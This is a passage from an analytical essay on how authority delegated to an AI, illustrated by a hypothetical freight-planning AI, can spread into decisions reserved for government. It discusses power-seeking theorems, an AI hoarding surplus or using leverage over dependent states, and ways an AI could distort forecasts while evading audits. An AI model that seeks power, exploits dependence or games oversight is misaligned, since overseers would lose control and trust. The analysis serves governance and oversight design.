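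The covenants protected Moses from the legislature for about thirty years, but only as long as somebody was willing to enforce them. A freight AI with permission to borrow could restrict parliament in a similar way, for instance by promising lenders that it would keep control of port charges until they were repaid.

### The argument that almost any goal favours gathering resources

Moses was unusually ambitious, and an AI might not be. But some writers argue that an AI would gather resources whatever it wanted. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). They hold that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The argument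 has roughly these steps:

1. The AI has goals, and it chooses actions by how well they serve those goals.
2. For most goals, having more money, computing power and other general resources would make success more likely.
3. The AI is capable enough to realise this, and can get the resources at a cost worth paying.
4. So the AI will probably try to get them.

Bostrom's own statement goes directly from the second step to the fourth. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this is too quick, because the money in a bank would be useful, yet most people wouldn't rob one even if they could get away with it. They also care about things like fairness and the law. Thorstad adds that the usual argument for human extinction requires the much stronger conclusion that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

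Leakage can occur even if that stronger conclusion is false. A freight AI that quietly built up two billion in savings, with no aim of taking over anything, would still be better able to steer reserved decisions.

### Why keeping options open is usually optimal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure an agent's power in a situation by averaging how well it could do from there across many possible goals. An action seeks power if it leads to situations where this average is higher.

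Suppose the freight AI can either spend its surplus now on a rail yard, which commits it to network A, or keep the surplus and choose later among networks B, C and D. The AI cares only about which network it ends up with. We don't know how much it values each one, so we treat the four values as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

Each network is then equally likely to be the AI's favourite, with probability 1/4. Spending now is optimal only if the favourite is A. Keeping the surplus is optimal if the favourite is B, C or D, so its probability is

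P(keep the surplus) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

With n networks to choose from later instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1). This doesn't require the AI to like money, because keeping the money is more likely to be a step toward whatever it does like.

Keeping the surplus is optimal more often, and it also gives the AI more power, measured by the value it can expect. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, an AI committed to A can expect 1/2. An AI that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4, because the expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1).

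The theorem doesn't require random values. Take any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, and assign them to the networks in each of the 24 possible orders. The 10 lands on A in only six of them, so three-quarters of the rearrangements favour keeping the surplus, whichever four numbers you start with. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if the situations reachable through one action include a copy of those reachable through another, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any set of rewards. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this bound to at least three-quarters in a small example like ours. The share could be far higher in a game with many more options. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million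 would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The result depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If it cares only about its next step, it compares the rail yard with the full bank account and ignores the networks. Each is then equally likely to be better, and the tendency to keep options open disappears.

The result also depends on how you count outcomes. Suppose the AI could paint the yard red, green or blue, and we gave each colour its own random value. Spending now and waiting would then lead to three outcomes each, and spending now would be optimal half the time. Counting the colours separately seems silly, because hardly any realistic goal would value them differently. But that judgement relies on an assumption about which goals are realistic, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

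### Objections and replies

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also imagines an AI with random desires, and asks which choices rationality would make more likely than they would be by chance. The paper finds biases towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve the AI's present desires, or offer more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Having more choices is not the same as having more resources, and it has drawbacks, since more options take longer to consider and can make others resentful.

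For an AI with a budget, though, the two often go together. In the freight example, the surplus gives the AI its later choices. Gallow accepts that they may overlap in particular decisions, and delegates ordinarily have to decide whether to spend a reserve.

Gallow also objects, much as Thorstad does, that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a very capable AI could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is already assuming something about the AI's desires.

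The objection has less force when the principal provides the resources. A freight AI wouldn't have to raise its own money, because parliament would have given it a budget and perhaps the right to charge for berths. It would only have to leave some of the money unspent. Moses didn't have to get rich either; he mainly had to keep the authority from closing.

Other critics question different parts of the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal and argues that the available accounts don't support a dangerous form of convergence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with one of Gallow's findings. That dispute matters less for a bounded mandate, where the main concern is which resources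 the AI holds.

The most serious difficulty is that the original theorem describes optimal policies, the best possible ways of acting for a given reward. Turner and colleagues left extending it to real, trained systems to future work, which Turner took up in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Turner's work with Tadepalli showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal if it can be retargeted, which means roughly that changing some setting, such as its reward, would reliably redirect it towards other outcomes.

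But Turner later argued, in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes a system's habits and that the system may never come to care about the reward itself. If so, you can't directly infer what a particular trained system will do from a theorem about most reward functions. Developers also don't pick goals at random. A freight AI trained for years on examples in which it handed back its surplus might learn to hand it back.

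The argument is therefore a reason to expect far-sighted, goal-directed systems to keep their options open, other things being equal. It is a much weaker guide to how any one system will behave, and a ministry would learn more by watching what its own AI does with spare money.

### Whether a goal limited to the domain removes the incentive

An AI that cares only about freight may still seek things outside freight, because limiting what an AI wants doesn't limit the means it would use to get it. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to everyone on Earth so that it can test its drugs, even though its goal stays within drug research. A freight AI might want more computing power to plan better routes, or a friendlier transport minister to approve a new port.

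Thorstad replies that modern language models understand instructions far better than Russell's imaginary machine. GPT-4o said no when asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that an AI would follow a crude goal to the letter. It is weaker evidence that an AI wouldn't hoard resources, because a model that would never infect anyone might still consider a large cash reserve acceptable, as most human managers do.

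Some narrow goals remove the incentive to gain power. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve itself, since that would only make you wait longer. This is mainly because the AI can finish the job completely and soon, and every detour counts against it, rather than because milk is a narrow subject. "Deliver these 400 containers by Friday" is similar, but "keep the country's freight moving" has no end, which leaves plenty of time for power gained early to become useful.

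A principal could therefore weaken the incentive by giving the AI a series of short jobs. But much of the reason for handing over freight was to have it planned years ahead. The AI would be safer if it didn't care whether the ports would have enough cranes in 2040, but someone else would then have to do that planning.

Changing the AI's goals also does not constrain the people who control it. The Triborough bridge would have produced a surplus under any chairman, and a freight system that charged for berths could produce one even if the AI had no wish to keep it. The transport minister or the developer might want to use that money. Parliament could constrain the AI, the minister and the developer alike by requiring the system to pay its surplus into the treasury every year, and by refusing to honour any promise to lenders that outlasts the mandate. Those two rules would have prevented Moses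 from building power the way he did, and parliament could enforce them without knowing what the AI wants.

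## Information: when advice becomes control

Parliament could collect the freight AI's surplus every year, but not what the AI had learned from running the network. People who know less than their adviser often have good reason to follow the advice, so an AI that knows enough can end up making decisions that formally belong to someone else.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

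In their model, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects, of which at most one can go ahead. The projects look identical at first, and some would turn out very badly, so nobody wants to pick one at random. The agent studies them and, with probability e, learns what each would be worth to both parties. Otherwise the agent learns nothing. The principal also studies them, and succeeds with probability E. (This E is a probability, unrelated to the effective authority E(P, B) defined earlier.)

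An informed principal picks her favourite option, whatever the agent suggests. An uninformed principal accepts an informed agent's suggestion, which will be the agent's favourite. So the agent in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is.

Suppose a minister masters 20% of the questions that reach her desk and her AI adviser masters 90%. Then E = 0.2, e = 0.9, and

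(1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72.

The AI in effect decides 72% of the questions and the minister decides 20%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The minister could overrule the AI every time, but she usually has no basis for doing so.

This works only if the two parties' interests are aligned enough. Let V be the value to the principal of her favourite project, and αV the value she can expect from the agent's favourite, where α is at most 1. Doing nothing is worth zero, so she should accept the agent's suggestion as long as αV is positive. Leaving aside the effort of study, the minister's expected payoff is 0.2V + 0.72αV. If α is only 0.5, she can expect 0.56V, compared with 0.2V without an adviser. So it can be rational to follow an adviser whose aims are quite different from one's own. If the adviser's favourites would harm her on average, she should ignore them, and the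 adviser has no real authority.

A better adviser also gives the principal less reason to study. If she learns about the projects herself, she gets V instead of the eαV she could expect by relying on the agent, so learning is worth (1 − eα)V to her. With α = 0.9, that is 0.55V if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 0.19V if it succeeds 90% of the time. A sensible minister will therefore study less as the AI improves, which further increases the AI's share of the decisions. Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved, and then only have time to approve it.

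Two parts of the model fit AI less well. A human agent who expects to be overruled puts in less effort, which is a drawback of close supervision. A ministry could avoid this drawback with an AI that does the same analysis whether or not it expects to be overruled. The model also assumes that an uninformed agent admits it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that people often signal the limits of what they know, whereas current AI systems are about equally fluent whether or not they have a sound basis for an answer. In the 8% of cases where neither party knows enough, the minister might then approve a guess when doing nothing would have been better.

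### What freight data reveals about everything else

Parliament meant the AI to have real authority over freight. Leakage occurs when that authority extends to reserved decisions, and the data the AI needs for its job makes this more likely.

The AI has to know about shipments to route them, so it could often infer a plan before anyone announced it. An army that is about to move sends fuel and ammunition ahead of its troops, a carmaker that plans to close a factory orders less steel, and a health ministry that expects an epidemic books refrigerated trucks. The AI's e has risen for questions about defence, industry and health, although its mandate and permissions have not changed.

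Strava, a fitness app, revealed military information in a similar way. The company collected users' exercise routes to help them track their runs, then published a world map of those routes. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that soldiers' jogs on the map traced the layout of bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

Knowing about the ammunition gives the AI no influence over defence policy as long as it talks only about trains. But the defence minister will at some point ask whether the railways could support an operation by March, and perhaps only the AI can answer. The AI's operator and developer could also use the data without waiting for anyone to ask. The transport minister could learn what cabinet colleagues were planning, and the developer could sell the carmaker's shares.

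### Official secrets and Hoover's files

A delegate's real authority also grows when the principal knows less. The sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy Aghion and Tirole follow, thought officials keep things secret partly for this reason. He called the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy" (translated in *Weber official secrets and bureaucratic warfare*, Harper's, 2009). Some secrecy has a professional purpose, but Weber thought bureaucracies extend it much further to protect themselves from criticism, and that they prefer a parliament that is badly informed and therefore powerless.

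An AI could leave parliament just as ignorant without hiding anything, if nobody could understand how it chose its routes. Its developer would have a motive closer to the one Weber described, and could refuse to explain the system because it was a trade secret.

The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model knows more than the principal about the options. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, also used embarrassing information about the principals themselves. His agents came across politicians' affairs and debts while investigating crime and subversion, and he kept some of the most sensitive reports in his own office, outside the bureau's central files.

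In early 1962 the FBI learned that a woman who had been telephoning President Kennedy's White House was also in touch with Sam Giancana, a Chicago gangster. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had lunch with Kennedy on 22 March. No record exists of what they said, but the Senate's Church Committee reported in 1975 that the last call between the woman and the White House took place a few hours later. Any president would want such a warning, but it would also have shown Kennedy what the FBI knew, even if Hoover made no threat.

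William Sullivan, a senior official whom Hoover forced out in 1971, said the bureau did much the same with senators. An agent would tell a senator that the FBI had happened to find something about his daughter and thought he would want to know. Sullivan had a grudge, and clear evidence of outright blackmail is scarce. But Richard Nixon, who wanted to replace Hoover in 1971, worried about what Hoover might do, and Hoover kept his job. On a White House tape from that October, Nixon says Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me".

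The files explain only part of this. Hoover was popular, and presidents found him useful. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement in 1964, and that same year had the FBI report on civil rights activists at the Democratic convention. So the bureau's information gave power to the president as well as to Hoover.

Limits on what the FBI could keep, or on how long one person could run it, would have been useful. Giving presidents better information wouldn't have helped, since they already knew about their own affairs. In 1976, Congress restricted directors to a single ten-year term. A parliament could similarly limit what the freight system keeps by requiring it to delete most booking records after delivery, so that it doesn't build up decades of evidence about who shipped what to whom.

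### Why research is the hardest domain to bound

Anyone who knows about a scientific finding can use it anywhere, and nobody can take it back. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported changing their drug-design software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists didn't have to extend the software to a new subject, because designing drugs and designing poisons draw on the same knowledge of chemistry.

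Mathematics is even harder to confine. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Meanwhile, the companies had begun to report more serious progress in private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help to break encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. In a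 separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

The next day, the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. The NSA then disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

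Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses didn't affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were not publishing their methods, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

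No government had put these models in charge of cryptography, so this isn't a case of authority spreading from a public mandate. But the companies learned something about national security and banking by testing their own products, which gave them a say in when the public would hear about it. If a health ministry's research AI made a comparable discovery, the ministry would still have the formal right to decide on its release, but the AI, its developer and perhaps its operator would already have the information.

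The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that anyone can keep such discoveries inside a few labs or one country. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two rival labs found weaknesses separately, which gives the argument some support. Restricting access can still give people time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

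### How far people follow AI advice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people accept advice because it is better than what they could do alone. Experiments suggest that people often accept AI advice even when it is bad.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying people small amounts for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them more willing to overrule it.

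Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already been trained to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. One group's recommendations were all correct, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. Because half of the second group's cases contained no error, the gap between the averages understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on a single case.

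People also act on AI advice in their own lives. In a British trial with 2,302 participants, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had some of them discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later said they had followed its advice.

None of these studies involved a ministry, which has specialists, meetings and sometimes weeks to decide. Puzzles also have a right answer, whereas a minister may reject advice because of political questions that an AI can't settle. So the four-in-five figure is not an estimate of how often a government would follow a freight AI. But the studies are evidence against assuming that people will notice bad advice just because they have to sign off on it.

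### Who chooses the options

An adviser can influence a decision without recommending anything, by choosing which options to present. If the freight AI offers the transport minister three routes for a new railway and all of them end at the same port, the minister can reject the route the AI prefers and still build the line to that port.

Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final say. Park's experiments tested a related limit on how far a model's recommendations can move. Each of 20 business scenarios had two defensible options. In one scenario, a food company's tests show contamination that is legal but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring the levels or stop to find the source. Park asked each model 50 times per scenario, first neutrally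 and then with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors.

When asked neutrally, small models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the more cautious or ethical option every time. Pressure changed the GPT model's majority recommendation in 15 of 60 cases (25.0%) and the Claude model's in one of 60 (1.7%). Park also compared versions of Meta's Llama model with and without the developer's later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and certain values. The model changed its recommendation in 20 of 30 eligible cases without this training and in five of 57 with it.

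In many of these scenarios, a company should be glad that the model didn't budge. The results are more worrying for choices where reasonable people disagree. When Park had the Llama models rank five groups whose interests a company might put first, the original version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. A company that relied on either model would inherit priorities that the developer had influenced, and it probably wouldn't know it.

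Park's results show that changing the prompt may not be enough to get a different recommendation, so a principal who wants one may need a different adviser. They don't show that managers overlook options an AI leaves out, because Park tested models rather than managers and supplied both options in the first experiment.

### Checking the advice

The obvious remedy is to give the principal other sources of information. A minister with two rival advisers doesn't have to master every question herself, because even if both are selective, each has a reason to point out what the other omitted.

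Independent data is often cheaper than a second adviser. The finance ministry could pay someone to count containers at a few ports each month and compare the totals with the freight AI's figures. Audits can also rely on small samples. If the AI has distorted 40 decisions and an auditor examines a random 5% of all its decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The auditor still has to recognise the distortion, which is difficult if each decision looks reasonable on its own.

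An auditor could also catch the 2% shift, which nobody would notice in a single cargo forecast, by averaging the errors of many forecasts. If honest forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3%, the average error across 36 forecasts has a standard deviation of 3%/√36 = 0.5%, so a constant 2% shift would stand out. Collecting 36 forecasts would take three years if they were monthly, but 36 years if they were yearly. An AI that raised some forecasts and lowered others could escape this test, so the ministry would also need to check whether the errors lined up with particular decisions.

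Published reasoning is useful when it includes something that other people can check. Dykstra warns that a plausible explanation can take the place of evidence, for example when an AI asserts that its patch has fixed a security hole. One of Dykstra's remedies is to use evidence that doesn't depend on the system whose work it supports, such as independent tests of the patch. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, shows how much the effort of checking can vary. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was subtler, and although a computer can check a formal proof, experts may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

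The most dangerous findings can't be checked this way because they are kept secret. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people not to ignore the NSA's December warning but said he couldn't give them all the details. Most organisations had to decide, without seeing the mathematics, whether to replace their encryption. Members of parliament would be in the same position if a research AI reported a danger too sensitive to explain to them. They could let a few trusted outsiders inspect the evidence, but would then depend on those outsiders' judgment.

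### Whether two similar AI advisers count as two

Suppose two advisers each get one question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in a hundred. If the second is also wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on five in a hundred, and a minister who relied on their agreement would be misled up to five times as often as she expected.

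AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

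Park's results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. When asked neutrally, the GPT and Claude models favoured the same option in all 20 scenarios, either because they shared a bias or because both had found the better answer. They differed more under pressure. In scenarios about the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed the GPT model's recommendation in 78% of cases and the Claude model's in 11%. How much a second model adds can therefore depend on the kind of question, and for some kinds it can be almost nothing.

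Before relying on two AI advisers, a ministry could give both of them old questions whose answers it now knows, and count how often they make the same mistake. Their overall rate of agreement would be misleading, because two excellent advisers would agree most of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The ministry should also include human specialists, whose mistakes are likely to be different. It should check where each adviser gets its facts, since two very different models that both used the freight AI's cargo figures would repeat any error in them.

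## Dependence: when others cannot do without the delegate

A ministry with good data and a second adviser could reject everything the freight AI told it, but it would still need the trains to run. Someone who controls something others need can often get concessions on unrelated matters. In negotiations, making cooperation on one issue depend on what the other side does about another is called issue linkage.

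### Emerson's theory of power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person, since the same person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another. On this theory, B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about a goal that A can help with. It falls with how easily B could reach that goal without A, taking into account what the alternatives would cost. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

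P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he deliberately doesn't restrict it to one subject. Someone who relies on a friend for love and respect may follow that friend into crime. Similarly, a state that needs its freight moved could change its planning law in exchange for that service. Power that comes from dependence is therefore very easy to transfer from one area to another.

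When one party depends much more than the other, four kinds of change can restore the balance:

1. The weaker party comes to want the goal less. A state could encourage factories to buy from nearby suppliers, so that less cargo has to travel.
2. The weaker party finds other sources. The state could keep a team of human dispatchers, or pay for a second AI.
3. The stronger party comes to want more from the weaker one. Emerson had status in mind, because groups give prestige to their most valued members partly to keep them from leaving.
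4. The stronger party loses its alternatives, usually because the weaker parties combine, as workers do in a union. Ports, shippers and ministries could agree that none of them would make a private deal with the AI or its developer.

Giving status looks the least promising for freight. An AI may not care about prestige, and if the state rewarded a developer with more public contracts, it would depend on that developer for more services.

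Emerson distinguished all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. If transport officials persuaded themselves that the developer's preferred planning rules were the best ones, they would feel better about adopting them but would be just as dependent when the developer made its next demand.

### What a stoppage is worth

Suppose the state would lose 10 units a week if all freight stopped. As a fallback, human dispatchers could run a reduced timetable, which would recover 6 of the 10 and leave a loss of 4. To avoid a stoppage, the state would concede anything in a reserved matter that meant a loss of less than 4 a week. If the fallback recovered 8, that limit would fall to 2, so recovering a third more would halve the most the state would concede.

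The limit applies to the total loss from all the concessions. If the state already loses 3 a week by exempting the developer from a safety rule, and granting a second demand would lose it another 2, the total would be 5 and the state would do better to face the stoppage.

The limit on what the state would concede rises as the AI's service improves. If the AI improved the network so much that a stoppage would cause a loss of 14, and the fallback still recovered only 6, the state would concede up to 8. The limit would also rise if the dispatchers got out of practice, because the fallback would then recover less.

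These figures are upper limits, because the state might not believe the threat. If it thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the AI would stop the trains, it would give up at most 1/4 × 4 = 1 unit a week. It might also refuse a small demand in order to discourage more.

### Influence without a threat

Officials may make much the same calculation even without a threat. Suppose the energy ministry has to ration electricity during a cold winter, and cutting power to the freight AI's data centres would save other users 1 unit a week. Officials think there is an even chance that the cut would stop the trains. With the fallback that recovers 6, the expected loss is 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 saved, so they exempt the data centres without the AI having to ask.

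Any system that ran the ports would need electricity, so the exemption alone isn't leakage. But if the AI could choose where to put its next data centre, officials might plan a power line to suit it, as the town's planners did with the bypass.

Emerson noted that one party's power over another becomes visible only when it demands something the other would rather refuse. The energy ministry could make such power easier to see by recording every option it rejected for the sake of freight, including those that never reached a minister.

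### Trade as a source of political influence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways that trade can make a country more powerful. The supply effect strengthens a country directly, by giving it imports it could use in a war. The influence effect comes from a trading partner's dependence, because the country can stop trading with a partner that would find it hard to replace the lost trade.

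In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2% of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria. Either government could have ended the trade, but the loss would have had little effect on Germany. Hirschman argued that Germany increased its suppliers' dependence by paying more than the world price for farm products, which made it harder for them to switch to other buyers. The exporters who profited had a reason to press their own governments for friendly relations with Germany.

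A freight AI could gain similar allies without awarding any contracts, because warehouse owners in a town with excellent rail service would also want to protect the arrangement.

Stockpiles are one defence. An interest.co.nz article on Hirschman gives the example of countries that now store rare earths and try to make their own semiconductors. If a freight stoppage lasted six weeks and caused a loss of 4 units a week, two weeks' worth of stored food, fuel and parts could reduce the total loss from 24 units to about 16.

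### SWIFT and Iran

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the analysis from pairs of countries to global networks, where traffic tends to concentrate in a few hubs. A government that has authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect").

One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European sanctions and pressure from the US Congress, SWIFT disconnected some Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. Newman thought the use of SWIFT had ultimately led Iran to sign the agreement,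 according to NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, a summary of a talk he gave. The European Union had also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so SWIFT wasn't the only source of pressure.

The governments that could give SWIFT orders gained the leverage, while SWIFT itself handled payment messages and had no demands of its own about uranium. A transport minister who could tell the freight AI whom to serve would have similar leverage.

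Shutting out one customer is also a more believable threat than stopping the whole network. A freight AI that halted every train would ruin the service it was supposed to provide. Sending one port town's cargo elsewhere might barely affect the network but eliminate most of the town's jobs, so its mayor would have good reason to cooperate with the AI.

### Whether leverage carries over

Lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director and Robert Bork, made an argument about monopolies that casts doubt on some of this. People had worried that a company with a monopoly in one market could get a second one by "tying", or refusing to sell the first product to anyone who doesn't also buy the second. The Chicago critics replied that there is only one monopoly profit, and the company can already collect it in the first market.

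Suppose a railway owns the only line to a mine. Moving the week's ore is worth 10 to the mine and costs the railway nothing, so the railway charges 10. The mine also buys insurance, which is worth 5 to it and costs 3 to provide. Competition keeps the price of insurance at 3, so the mine gains 2.

Now the railway insists on selling transport and insurance together. The package is worth 15 to the mine, but the mine could refuse it, buy only insurance elsewhere and still gain 2. It will therefore pay at most 13. Providing the insurance costs the railway 3, which leaves 10, the same as it made before. If the railway's insurance were worse, and worth only 4 to the mine, the mine would pay at most 12 and the railway would make 9.

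The same reasoning applies to concessions from a state. With the fallback that recovers 6 units a week, a freight company that already charged 4 above its costs would have no leverage left. To get a change in planning law that cost the state 1, it would have to cut that margin to 3.

The company might still accept the lower price in return for the new law, since it would gain 2 a week if the law were worth 3 to it. The Chicago argument limits the total that a company can extract, but the company can still take part of that total in political favours. Tying insurance was pointless because the railway could gain no more from it than it cost, whereas political favours are often worth far more to the recipient than they cost the government that grants them.

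In Hirschman's account, Germany made this kind of trade. It paid more than the world price, using less of its bargaining power to save money and keeping more of it for political influence.

### When the Chicago argument fails

The mine could always turn to other insurers because the example assumed they would stay in business whatever the railway did. Michael Whinston dropped that assumption in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990). If suppliers of the second product have large fixed costs, they need enough customers to cover them. A tie can take away so many customers that a rival leaves the market or never enters, and the monopolist can then raise its price in the second market.

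Whinston found that tying isn't always profitable. If the rival stays, a tie can lead to a price war that leaves the monopolist worse off. So when all customers value the first product equally, the monopolist has to commit to the tie in advance, for instance by building the two products as one. Tying can be profitable without such a commitment if their valuations differ.

If customers use the two products only together, the monopolist usually benefits from having good rivals in the second market, because they make its own product worth more. Whinston identified two exceptions. One arises when customers have an inferior substitute for the first product, and the other when the second product has uses that don't involve the first.

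Several of these conditions fit the company that develops a freight AI. Suppose it also sells customs software. The state might be the only possible customer in the country for a rival's customs software, and the rival could not survive losing it. The developer could commit itself to the tie by making the freight system work only with its own customs software. The state's human dispatchers are an inferior substitute for the AI, as in Whinston's first exception. With no rival customs software left, the state would have to buy the developer's customs software even while the dispatchers ran the trains, so being able to fall back on them would protect it less.

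However, the companies in Whinston's model want profit, and an AI might not. The Chicago argument assumes that the monopolist already charges the full price. If the freight AI charges only what the service costs, it has used none of its leverage, so the state would still concede up to 4 units a week in other matters. The same is true if the AI has to pay its surplus into the treasury every year, because the state gets the money back. That rule keeps the AI from building up funds, but it leaves the AI with bargaining power that an ordinary company would have used to charge a higher price. Giving the state a better fallback would reduce that power more reliably.

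Leverage may go unused. Electricity engineers could demand almost anything from a government, but they rarely ask for more than better pay. Emerson's explanation is that other people combine to keep such power within its domain. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean used the same sanctions to make the lecturer polish a car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. But this protection works only if people notice the demand, as they would with the car. If trains ran slightly late because of how a town's mayor voted, the town might never learn the reason.

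Governments also find it hard to link issues because, as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye pointed out in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), domestic groups resist having their interests traded away for someone else's. Farmers, for example, object when their government gives up export sales to get a military base. A single AI that managed all of a country's freight would have no such internal groups to object.

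### The US defence department and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much leverage an AI supplier has over a government. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The defence department's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no way to enforce these limits itself, since it could neither see how the department used the model nor switch it off. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

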